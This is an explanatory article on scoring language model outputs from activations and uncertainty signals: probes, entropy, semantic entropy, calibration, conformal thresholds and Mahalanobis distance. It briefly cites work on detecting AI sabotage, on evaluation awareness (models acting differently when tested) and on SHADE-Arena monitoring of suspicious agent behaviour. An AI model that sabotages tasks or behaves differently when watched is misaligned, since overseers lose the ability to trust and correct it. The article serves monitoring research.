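# Using internal activations and uncertainty signals to steer or filter language model outputs

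## What signals does a language model carry besides its text?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The reader sees only the chosen tokens, but the computation also produces the probabilities of all the other tokens and, at every layer of the network, a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation or hidden state. An internal signal is anything taken from this computation rather than from the text.

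Researchers were examining such signals by the early 1990s, mostly to find out what networks learn. Engineers have since found more practical uses. They can use a score computed from activations to trigger a refusal, send a conversation to a human reviewer or choose between several drafts. The score can require very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Adding numbers to the activations while the model writes can also change what it writes.

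### From token to probability

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025, so its dimensions are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers and a vector length of 2,880. Each token enters the model as an index number, and a look-up table called the embedding matrix converts that index into the token's initial vector of 2,880 numbers.

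Like most current language models, gpt-oss-120b is a transformer, a network in which each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block forms a weighted sum of information from the current position and earlier ones, which is how the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and neither overwrites it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the state after layer ℓ is

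h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays in it until a later layer removes it.

After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. In a three-token vocabulary, logits of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05 would give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for the whole path.

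The states after the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b contain 103,680 numbers for a single token and more than a hundred million for a prompt of a thousand tokens. That is too many to inspect by eye. Methods for reading these states differ mainly in how much of the vector they use at once.

### Neurons, directions and features

The smallest unit is the neuron. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for a single value inside the feed-forward block, just after the nonlinear function. They restrict it this way because the function acts on each value separately, so a single value there may mean something by itself. The residual stream has no such function. If one rotated all its vectors, and rotated the matrices that act on them to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single number in a residual-stream vector to mean something by itself.

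Neurons are also hard to interpret, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so three neurons represent three concepts but no neuron is dedicated to just one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every concept.

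Concepts may correspond to directions in the whole activation space rather than to single neurons. Under this "linear representation hypothesis", the inner product φ·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) measures how strongly the concept with direction φ is present in the activation h. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear methods succeed across many models and concepts, but there are well-documented representations that no single direction captures.

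The "logit lens", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the final unembedding to the whole activation vector at that layer, which gives a tentative distribution over next tokens. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, but the result can be noisy in early layers.

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once, and without being told which concepts to find. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder that maps an activation h to a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder D that rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

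‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z, penalises the use of many components. The weight λ sets the balance between them. What results is a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active for any token. Each is a sparse autoencoder feature. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained one at OpenAI on activations from GPT-4o, with about 512,000 features and 64 active per token.

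People name the autoencoder's features by looking at the texts on which each one is active, and a name can make a feature seem more specific than it is. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### The probability distribution and its entropy

At the end of the path the signal is much easier to understand, since each number is the probability of a particular token. The standard one-number summary is entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is:

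H = −Σ p ln p.

For next-token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms in the entropy sum are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model had put 0.98 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy would be 0.11. An even split over three tokens gives 1.10, and an even split over the full vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b would give about 12.2.

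Two cautions about entropy come from *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026). First, most systems divide the logits by a "temperature" before sampling, which changes the distribution. At temperature 2, the probabilities above become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 and the entropy rises to 1.02, although nothing inside the network has changed. Herbold and Lemmerich treat a change of temperature as, in effect, a change of model. Second, entropy can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. Asked for the capital of Scotland, a model may split its probability between "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh". The entropy at the first token is then high even though the fact is not in doubt.

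### How a probe turns an activation into a score

Entropy needs no training. Most other questions about an activation do, because nobody knows beforehand which direction, if any, goes with "harmful" or "incorrect". A probe finds one from examples. In its simplest form it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. When w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88; when it is 0, p is 0.5; and when it is −2, p is 0.12.

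To learn w, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model and stores one activation per text. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them to reduce the logistic loss, which is −ln p for a text that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that lacks it. Suppose the property is harmfulness and the probe gives a harmful text p = 0.12. The loss is 2.12, and the correction moves w towards that text's activation by an amount proportional to the error, 0.88. A harmless text with too high a score moves w away from its activation. The language model's own weights do not change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. It also noted that this fitting problem is convex, so training cannot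 get stuck in a poor local solution.

Even these simple probes vary. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the difference between the average activation on test prompts and the average on deployment prompts as its direction, rather than fitting one with a logistic loss. Probes on long texts need a way to combine scores across tokens, and the linear baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages them.

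Tillman and Mossing compared probes on a model's activations with simply asking the model. They asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained, say, harassment, and took the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" as a score. With enough labelled examples, probes beat this reasonable baseline, most clearly at recognising wrong answers to obscure factual questions. The best layer to probe was about three quarters of the way through the model. Tillman and Mossing note that their baseline probably understates what asking can do, because they gave GPT-4o no room to reason before answering.

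### Four things to do with a score

The mildest use of these signals is to withhold or block text. In selective answering, the system answers only if a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Filtering is the broader term for blocking, withholding or escalating an input or output because of a score. Both change what happens to the text but not what the model computes.

A system can also use a score to choose between texts. In best-of-N, it samples N answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest score. This is less demanding than filtering because the score only has to compare answers to one question, but it fails when all N answers are wrong.

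Steering uses an internal signal to change the model's computation. The system adds a vector to the activations during generation to make some behaviour more or less likely, so the model may produce text it would not have written otherwise. Training goes further because it changes the weights. A developer can reward or penalise the model according to an internal signal, but the trained model may no longer represent the property in the way the signal was built to detect.

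### How to judge a score

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

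Acting on the scores requires a threshold. At 0.45, the probe flags one of the two harmless requests, a false positive rate of 50 per cent, and misses one of the three harmful ones, a false negative rate of 33 per cent. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate and tends to raise the false negative rate.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how well a detector performs at the threshold in use. For example, one detector might rank 90 per cent of the harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10 per cent below every harmless case. Another might rank 10 per cent of the harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 90 per cent below every harmful case. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the first catches 90 per cent of the harmful cases and the second catches none.

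When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers are right. A model that gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident by 0.2 if 60 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, if 70 of 100 answers at 0.9 confidence are right and 50 of 100 at 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.15.

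A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose two correct answers receive scores of 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong ones receive 0.97 and 0.96. The AUROC is 1 because every correct answer outranks every wrong one, but the average confidence is 0.975 and only half the answers are right, a gap of 0.475. A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as when every answer receives 0.5 and half are right. Best-of-N needs only a good ranking, but a rule such as "answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 90 per cent" needs calibrated scores.

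### A useful signal may explain nothing

None of these measures shows why a signal works. Held-out data can settle whether a signal is good enough to filter or steer outputs, but whether it explains anything about the model is a separate question. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property but doesn't show whether the model uses that property in its own predictions.

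An early result of Alain and Bengio shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. They attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The best probe cut the test error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, using layers whose weights were still random. The improvement in classification was real, but it could not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

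The same caution applies to current language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained 7,744 probes on two versions of a model doing arithmetic. The probes could decode the carries fairly well, but the paper does not conclude from this that the decoded direction controls the calculation. To show that, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. A successful intervention is stronger evidence, but it can still miss part of the mechanism. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that other, unidentified structures may also play a part in refusal.

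## Can uncertainty show which answers to withhold?

In selective answering, a system abstains when its confidence score is below a threshold. The user then sees something like "I don't know", or the question goes to a person. Developers usually choose the threshold using a calibration set of questions with known answers, as Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues did in *HARMONY* (2025). Abstaining doesn't improve the model's answers, so its value depends on whether the low scores fall mostly on wrong answers.

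### What a threshold costs

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Its correct answers have scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.55, and its wrong answers have scores of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.40.

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among answers shown | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 1 |
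| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes the last error, which scored 0.88, but also removes three more correct answers. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A threshold of 0.70 is better than answering everything if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. The best threshold depends on the use, so a customer support system and a trivia system could reasonably apply different thresholds to the same score.

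### Scores from a single answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get low values simply for being long. The usual correction takes the geometric mean, which gives the length-normalised sequence probability:

P̃ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L).

Here L is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model assigned to token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the product of their probabilities is 0.35, but P̃ is 0.9. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1/P̃.

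P̃ gives every token equal weight, so it can hide a low probability for the one that matters. If nine tokens of a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the last digit of a year, has 0.5, P̃ is still 0.92, although the year may be all the user wanted. One unusual word can also drag down the score of an otherwise confident answer, as Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*.

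The entropy of the next-token distribution can also serve as a score for a whole answer. If H_t is the entropy just before token t, the average is

H̄ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L) / L.

A system that uses H̄ abstains above the threshold, not below it. Averaging dilutes the important tokens here too.

One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, as a percentage. This stated confidence is text rather than an internal signal, but it is available even for commercial models that provide only text. The evidence for it is mixed. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.610 and an ECE of 0.299 on 1,953 answers to mostly difficult benchmark questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports higher AUROCs on a set of safety-related tasks, 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash.

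Hayes and colleagues also tried to correct the stated figures with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and b on labelled examples and replaces a score c with sigmoid(a·c + b). The ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610 because Platt scaling with a positive a doesn't change the order of the scores. For the same reason, Platt scaling can't improve the choice of which answers to withhold first.

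### Semantic entropy

Scores computed from token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts, as in the earlier example of the capital of Scotland. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) proposes measuring uncertainty over meanings instead.

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question, typically about ten. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the probability p(C) of a group C is the share of the samples that fall into it. (Another version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in the group.) The score is the entropy over groups:

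SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and of ten sampled answers, six give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1923. The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. If all ten samples give 1932 in different wordings, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. Counting each wording as a separate answer would have given ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

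The score depends on how well the comparison model groups the sampled answers. If the model puts "1932" and "March 1932" in different groups because the first doesn't imply the second, the entropy rises even though the samples agree on the year. Long answers are harder to group because two paragraphs can agree on four facts and differ on a fifth.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) counted the tokens generated by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Semantic entropy required 196 tokens per question, compared with 19 for a single answer. The extra tokens did not always lead to a higher AUROC. On questions about medical records (emrQA), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.770 for a score that Zhu and colleagues computed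 from part of one answer. On questions about news articles (NewsQA), semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.761 compared with 0.750.

### Reading confidence from activations

Semantic entropy probes avoid most of that computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced them in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). For each training question, they sample several answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. They then train a linear probe to predict that label from the activation of a single token. In use, the probe needs only one forward pass, and it can use an activation from the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

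These probes also don't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, because the training labels come from the model's own samples. But they learn to predict disagreement among samples, which is a proxy for error. When a wrong answer has low semantic entropy, even a perfect probe will give it a low score.

Huang and colleagues trained a confidence score directly on whether answers were correct. They work at the bank Capital One, where customer-support staff ask questions of a system that retrieves passages from internal documents and uses a language model to write an answer. To score an answer, they run the question, the retrieved passages and the answer through Llama 3.1 8B and keep one layer's activations for each token of the answer. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time, turns these activations into a score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues say that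 a simple feed-forward network did not capture the dependence between successive tokens.

The training labels come from staff who rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and experts then review a sample of the rated answers. The loss combines cross-entropy (the logistic loss of the previous section), which rewards correct predictions, with a penalty on the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each training batch. This penalty is a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small gaps but only linearly with large ones, so noisy batches have less influence. Adding this penalty raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.772. A score based on the model's logits reached 0.663, and a commercial detector that compares answers with their sources reached 0.634 after fine-tuning.

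At a threshold of 0.5, the system withheld 29.9 per cent of answers, which raised the share of correct answers among those it displayed from 90 to 95 per cent. The counts below, converted from the published rates, make the tradeoff clearer. They are approximate because Huang and colleagues round precision to two digits.

| Threshold | Withheld, of 1,000 answers | Wrong answers still shown | Correct answers withheld |
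|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 51 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 299 | 35 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 520 | 14 | 434 |

Most of the benefit comes at the lowest threshold. The 144 answers withheld at 0.1 include about half of all the errors. Raising the threshold to 0.5 withholds another 155 answers, and roughly nine in ten of those are correct. A bank may well accept losing these correct answers, since staff can look up the document themselves, but the headline 95 per cent precision doesn't reflect the loss.

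Stopping at layer 16 of the model's 32 gave a precision of 0.97 with 31.3 per cent of answers withheld. In one set-up, it also cut the average time for computing the score from 221 to 139 milliseconds. The method still has to process the text a second time after the answer is complete, and each new language model needs its own trained confidence network. The documents and ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

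### Do probes beat scores computed from the output?

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found a very large advantage for activations, compared with the moderate one Huang and colleagues found. Their probes detect invented names, dates and citations token by token. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by checking each item on the web. On long factual answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 and perplexity 0.46, both close to chance. A linear probe reached 0.90 and a multilayer (MLP) probe 0.95. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, entropy detected 11 per cent of the invented tokens, the linear probe 69 per cent and the MLP probe 70 per cent.

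On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.31. A value below 0.5 means that invented tokens tended to have lower entropy than genuine ones. One possible reason is that the rest of an invented name is easy to predict once the model has written its first few letters. Reversing the entropy score would raise the AUROC to 0.69, still well below the linear probe's 0.83. The exact margins may be unreliable, because the paper gives identical four-digit values for accuracy and AUROC in every probe row, and one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

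Shi and colleagues compared how well different scores predict whether a complete answer by Qwen3.5-9B is correct, and found that none was best overall. They evaluated the scores using ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower values are better on both.

| Score | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier, raw | Brier after Platt scaling |
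|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| MLP probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Entropy over answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Before scaling, the probes look best. Afterwards, the linear probe has the worst ECE in the table and the best Brier score.

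These results are less contradictory than they appear. Liang and Wang judged single tokens, for which next-token entropy is a weak baseline. They call one baseline semantic entropy, but they define it as ordinary next-token entropy, with no sampling and no grouping by meaning. Shi and colleagues judged whole answers and compared probes with agreement among several samples, a much stronger method. The models and questions also differ, and no experiment here varies just one of these factors.

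The choice of metric also matters. Liang and Wang reported AUROC, which Platt scaling doesn't change, while Shi and colleagues compared ECE, which Platt scaling is meant to reduce. It's therefore unsurprising that output-based scores catch up on ECE after rescaling, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading much into this. When they fitted the scaling on all datasets together, the ECE of the output-based scores for the commercial models fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 overall. It remained between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets, because the overall figure let overconfidence on one kind of question cancel underconfidence on another.

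Probes also learn from labelled examples, which entropy and perplexity do not use, and this advantage does not depend on activations. Hayes and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio on 32,419 marked answers from seven language models. It reads only the question and the text of the answer, without activations or probabilities, and it reached an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the probe experiments, which used different data. Still, when a supervised probe beats an untrained formula, part of its lead may come from the labels, so a fair test of activations would compare the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same labels.

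Activations and output probabilities may also work better together. Mushtaq and colleagues fed both, along with the text of the question and answer, into one network that scores answers to questions about images. Across two datasets and four models, the network matched or beat the alternatives, improving AUROC by up to 5 per cent.

### Cheaper estimates

Researchers in two lines of work from 2026 try to further reduce the computation needed for a confidence score. Zhu and colleagues ask how much of an answer the system has to generate before it can judge the answer. Their score, Logit Magnitude, uses the raw logits because softmax keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, which Zhu and colleagues argue is informative. They compute the size of the largest positive logits at each token and average the M highest values so far. Generation stops if no new token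 has entered the top M for a set number of steps.

For Qwen3.5-4B on NewsQA, the early-stopped score had an AUROC of 0.750 after an average of 11.7 tokens, compared with 0.751 for the full answer after 15.7. Stopping early saved only four tokens on average because the answers were short. Zhu and colleagues did not test long-form answers, where it would save more. They report that the score failed for Llama 3 on medical records and attribute this to badly calibrated logits, but they have not established when this happens.

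The paper's second method, MetaUE, uses a small network to predict the Logit Magnitude score from the prompt alone. On NewsQA it reached 0.717 for the same model. MetaUE can send a difficult question elsewhere before the model generates anything. But it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same prompt, because both get the same score.

On 397 test questions that some models answered correctly and others incorrectly, Pinocchio tended to rank the correct answers higher, so it was not merely recognising hard questions. A version with 0.8 billion parameters kept 99 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter version's AUROC. Pinocchio also uses labels showing which benchmark a question came from and which model answered it. A deployed system may lack these labels, and without them Pinocchio's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813.

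### When a threshold carries a guarantee

None of these scores guarantees a limit on future errors. A developer who picks the threshold that worked best on old questions can only hope it will work similarly on new ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that provides a guarantee by turning any score into a rule with a bounded error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their system deletes doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer.

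The developer first collects n answers, splits each into separate claims, gives every claim a confidence score and has someone mark it true or false. For each answer i, let r_i be the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. To allow an error rate of α, sort these n values and let the threshold τ be the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

rounded up to a whole number. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim with a score of τ or lower. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, k is 90.

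The guarantee assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The new answer's value of r is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it's no higher than the ninetieth smallest of the old values. In that case, every false claim scores τ or lower and gets deleted.

The proof doesn't require a good score, which makes the method attractive but its guarantee easy to misread. If a model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, the score is pure noise, and the rule is applied to whole answers, the system has to withhold about two thirds of its answers at random to keep the wrong answers it shows below 10 per cent of all questions. The guarantee then holds because the bound covers all questions and counts an abstention as a success, but 30 per cent of the answers that users see are still wrong.

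The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the old and new questions could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. New topics, updates to the model or its prompt, and users who search for questions that defeat the filter all break this assumption. The labels must also be correct, which is hard to ensure when another language model assigns them. The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set of 99 answers may fall a few points short.

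Hayes and colleagues found that Pinocchio was less well calibrated on answers from unfamiliar models. Its ECE was 0.107 on new questions answered by the models that supplied its training data, but 0.259 on answers from four open models that were not used in training. The AUROC on those answers was still 0.810. Platt scaling with about 100 marked answers from each new model reduced the ECE to 0.076. A conformal threshold would also need new calibration data after such a change, and the developer would have to notice the change first.

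Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee does not limit the error rate for any particular kind of question. Suppose 90 per cent of questions are routine, with errors on 5 per cent, and 10 per cent are medical, with errors on 55 per cent. The overall error rate is exactly 10 per cent, as guaranteed. Shi and colleagues observed the same problem when they found a gap between calibration over all datasets and calibration within each one. Calibrating separately for each kind of question helps if the developer can say in advance which kinds matter and has enough marked examples of each.

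### Consistent errors

The most serious weakness of uncertainty scores is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If all ten samples give the same false date, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when all ten are right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claimed only to detect wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, not errors that a model has learnt and repeats.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues drew five answers per question from Qwen3.5-9B and used the agreement among them as the confidence score. On SHADE-Arena, where the model has to judge whether an AI agent's behaviour in a long transcript is suspicious, 62 per cent of the items produced five identical answers, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.560. An idealised predictor, given whether four of the answers were correct, reached 0.900 when predicting whether the fifth was correct. Whether the model was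 right therefore depended mostly on the item, but agreement did little to identify the items it got wrong.

Hayes and colleagues tested semantic entropy and several related scores on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to difficult reasoning questions, and all the scores stayed near chance however many answers they sampled. The same code worked as expected on easy questions with short answers. Models that interpret images have another source of misplaced confidence, since they may choose a word because it commonly follows the words before it, whatever the picture shows. Mushtaq and colleagues show examples in which LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, gives confident wrong answers about photographs that don't contain the information needed to answer.

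Training a classifier on whether answers are correct helps somewhat, because it can learn that a certain kind of answer is often wrong even when the model shows no uncertainty. On SHADE-Arena, a trained confidence estimator that used the question, the model's reasoning and its answer raised the AUROC from 0.560 to 0.665, still far below 0.900. The improvement also depends on having labelled examples of the errors, and any errors the labellers share with the model will be marked as correct in the training data.

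Consistent errors also limit what a system gains by sending doubtful questions to people. Shi and colleagues collected answers from panels of three people on 3,957 items. The panels were right on 62.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent, but they made different mistakes, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0 per cent. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, scaling method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the more accurate source alone. A rule that calls in a person only when the model's confidence is low will tend to miss the model's confident mistakes.

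## Can the geometry of hidden states flag unusual or unreliable outputs?

A model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain in its output, so researchers have also looked for warning signs in its activations. Unlike the probes in the previous section, the scores in this section don't require answers labeled right or wrong. Most of them measure how far an activation lies from those that ordinary text produces, so a developer only has to collect such text. In principle, they could catch a failure nobody has anticipated.

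### Distance from ordinary activations

Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a plain straight-line distance is a poor measure of how unusual one is. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Here μ is the average activation on ordinary text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together.

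In a two-dimensional case with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance, the formula becomes √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25), where x₁ and x₂ are the shifts from the average. A shift of 2 along the first axis gives a distance of 1, and the same shift along the second gives 4. The second shift is much more surprising because the standard deviation is only 0.5 on that axis, compared with 2 on the first.

The distance also depends on how entries covary. If two entries both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an activation in which both rise by 1 has a distance of about 1.0. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the distance is about 4.5, although neither entry is unusual by itself.

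*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that ignores covariance and divides each entry by its standard deviation. It applies this to the change in activation from one layer to the next and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions that barely vary on clean inputs, like the second axis in the example.

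For a model with 2,880 numbers per activation, such as gpt-oss-120b, Σ has about 4.1 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 2,880 examples. Distances are also much larger than in two dimensions, because the squared distance of ordinary examples averages roughly the number of dimensions. A typical example therefore lies about 54 from the mean. Developers therefore set the threshold from data, for example at the distance that only 1 per cent of ordinary inputs exceed. Using a score this way to recognise inputs from an unfamiliar source is called out-of-distribution detection.

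### Why perplexity needed help

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the distance on models for summarising news and for translating between English and French in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained the summariser on BBC articles, averaged its final-layer activations over the tokens of each text, and computed the distance without the square root. The two shifts above would then score 1 and 16, in the same order. Their preferred score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text, so it is high for texts that resemble general web text more than they resemble BBC articles.

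Perplexity was poor at detecting unfamiliar articles. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.424, so the summariser tended to be slightly more confident on these than on the familiar BBC articles. The relative distance of the summariser's outputs reached an AUROC of 0.958. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model may well give a stock sentence like this a high probability, so its perplexity can be low even though it does not summarise the article.

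To see which scores predicted quality, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the scores with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For perplexity, τ was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chat dialogues.

They then combined the two scores by adding their percentile ranks. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110, so the system withholds it before a summary at the 60th and 30th, which gets 90. As an alternative, they combined the scores with a linear regression fitted to an automatic quality measure on a tenth of the data.

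| Score | τ with human ratings, BBC only | τ, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of outputs | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Combining the scores gave the best summaries at almost every abstention rate. But the first column shows that the distance predicts quality by picking out whole datasets that the summariser handles badly, such as Reddit posts. It is almost no use for telling a good summary of a BBC article from a bad one.

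### The spread of several answers

One can also measure how far a model's answers lie from each other. EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE*, starts with K sampled answers to one question, usually ten. For each answer it takes the activation of the last token at the middle layer and subtracts the average of that vector's entries. The K × K matrix Σ then holds the inner products between these vectors, and the score is

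E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets and α, set to 0.001, prevents the logarithm of zero.

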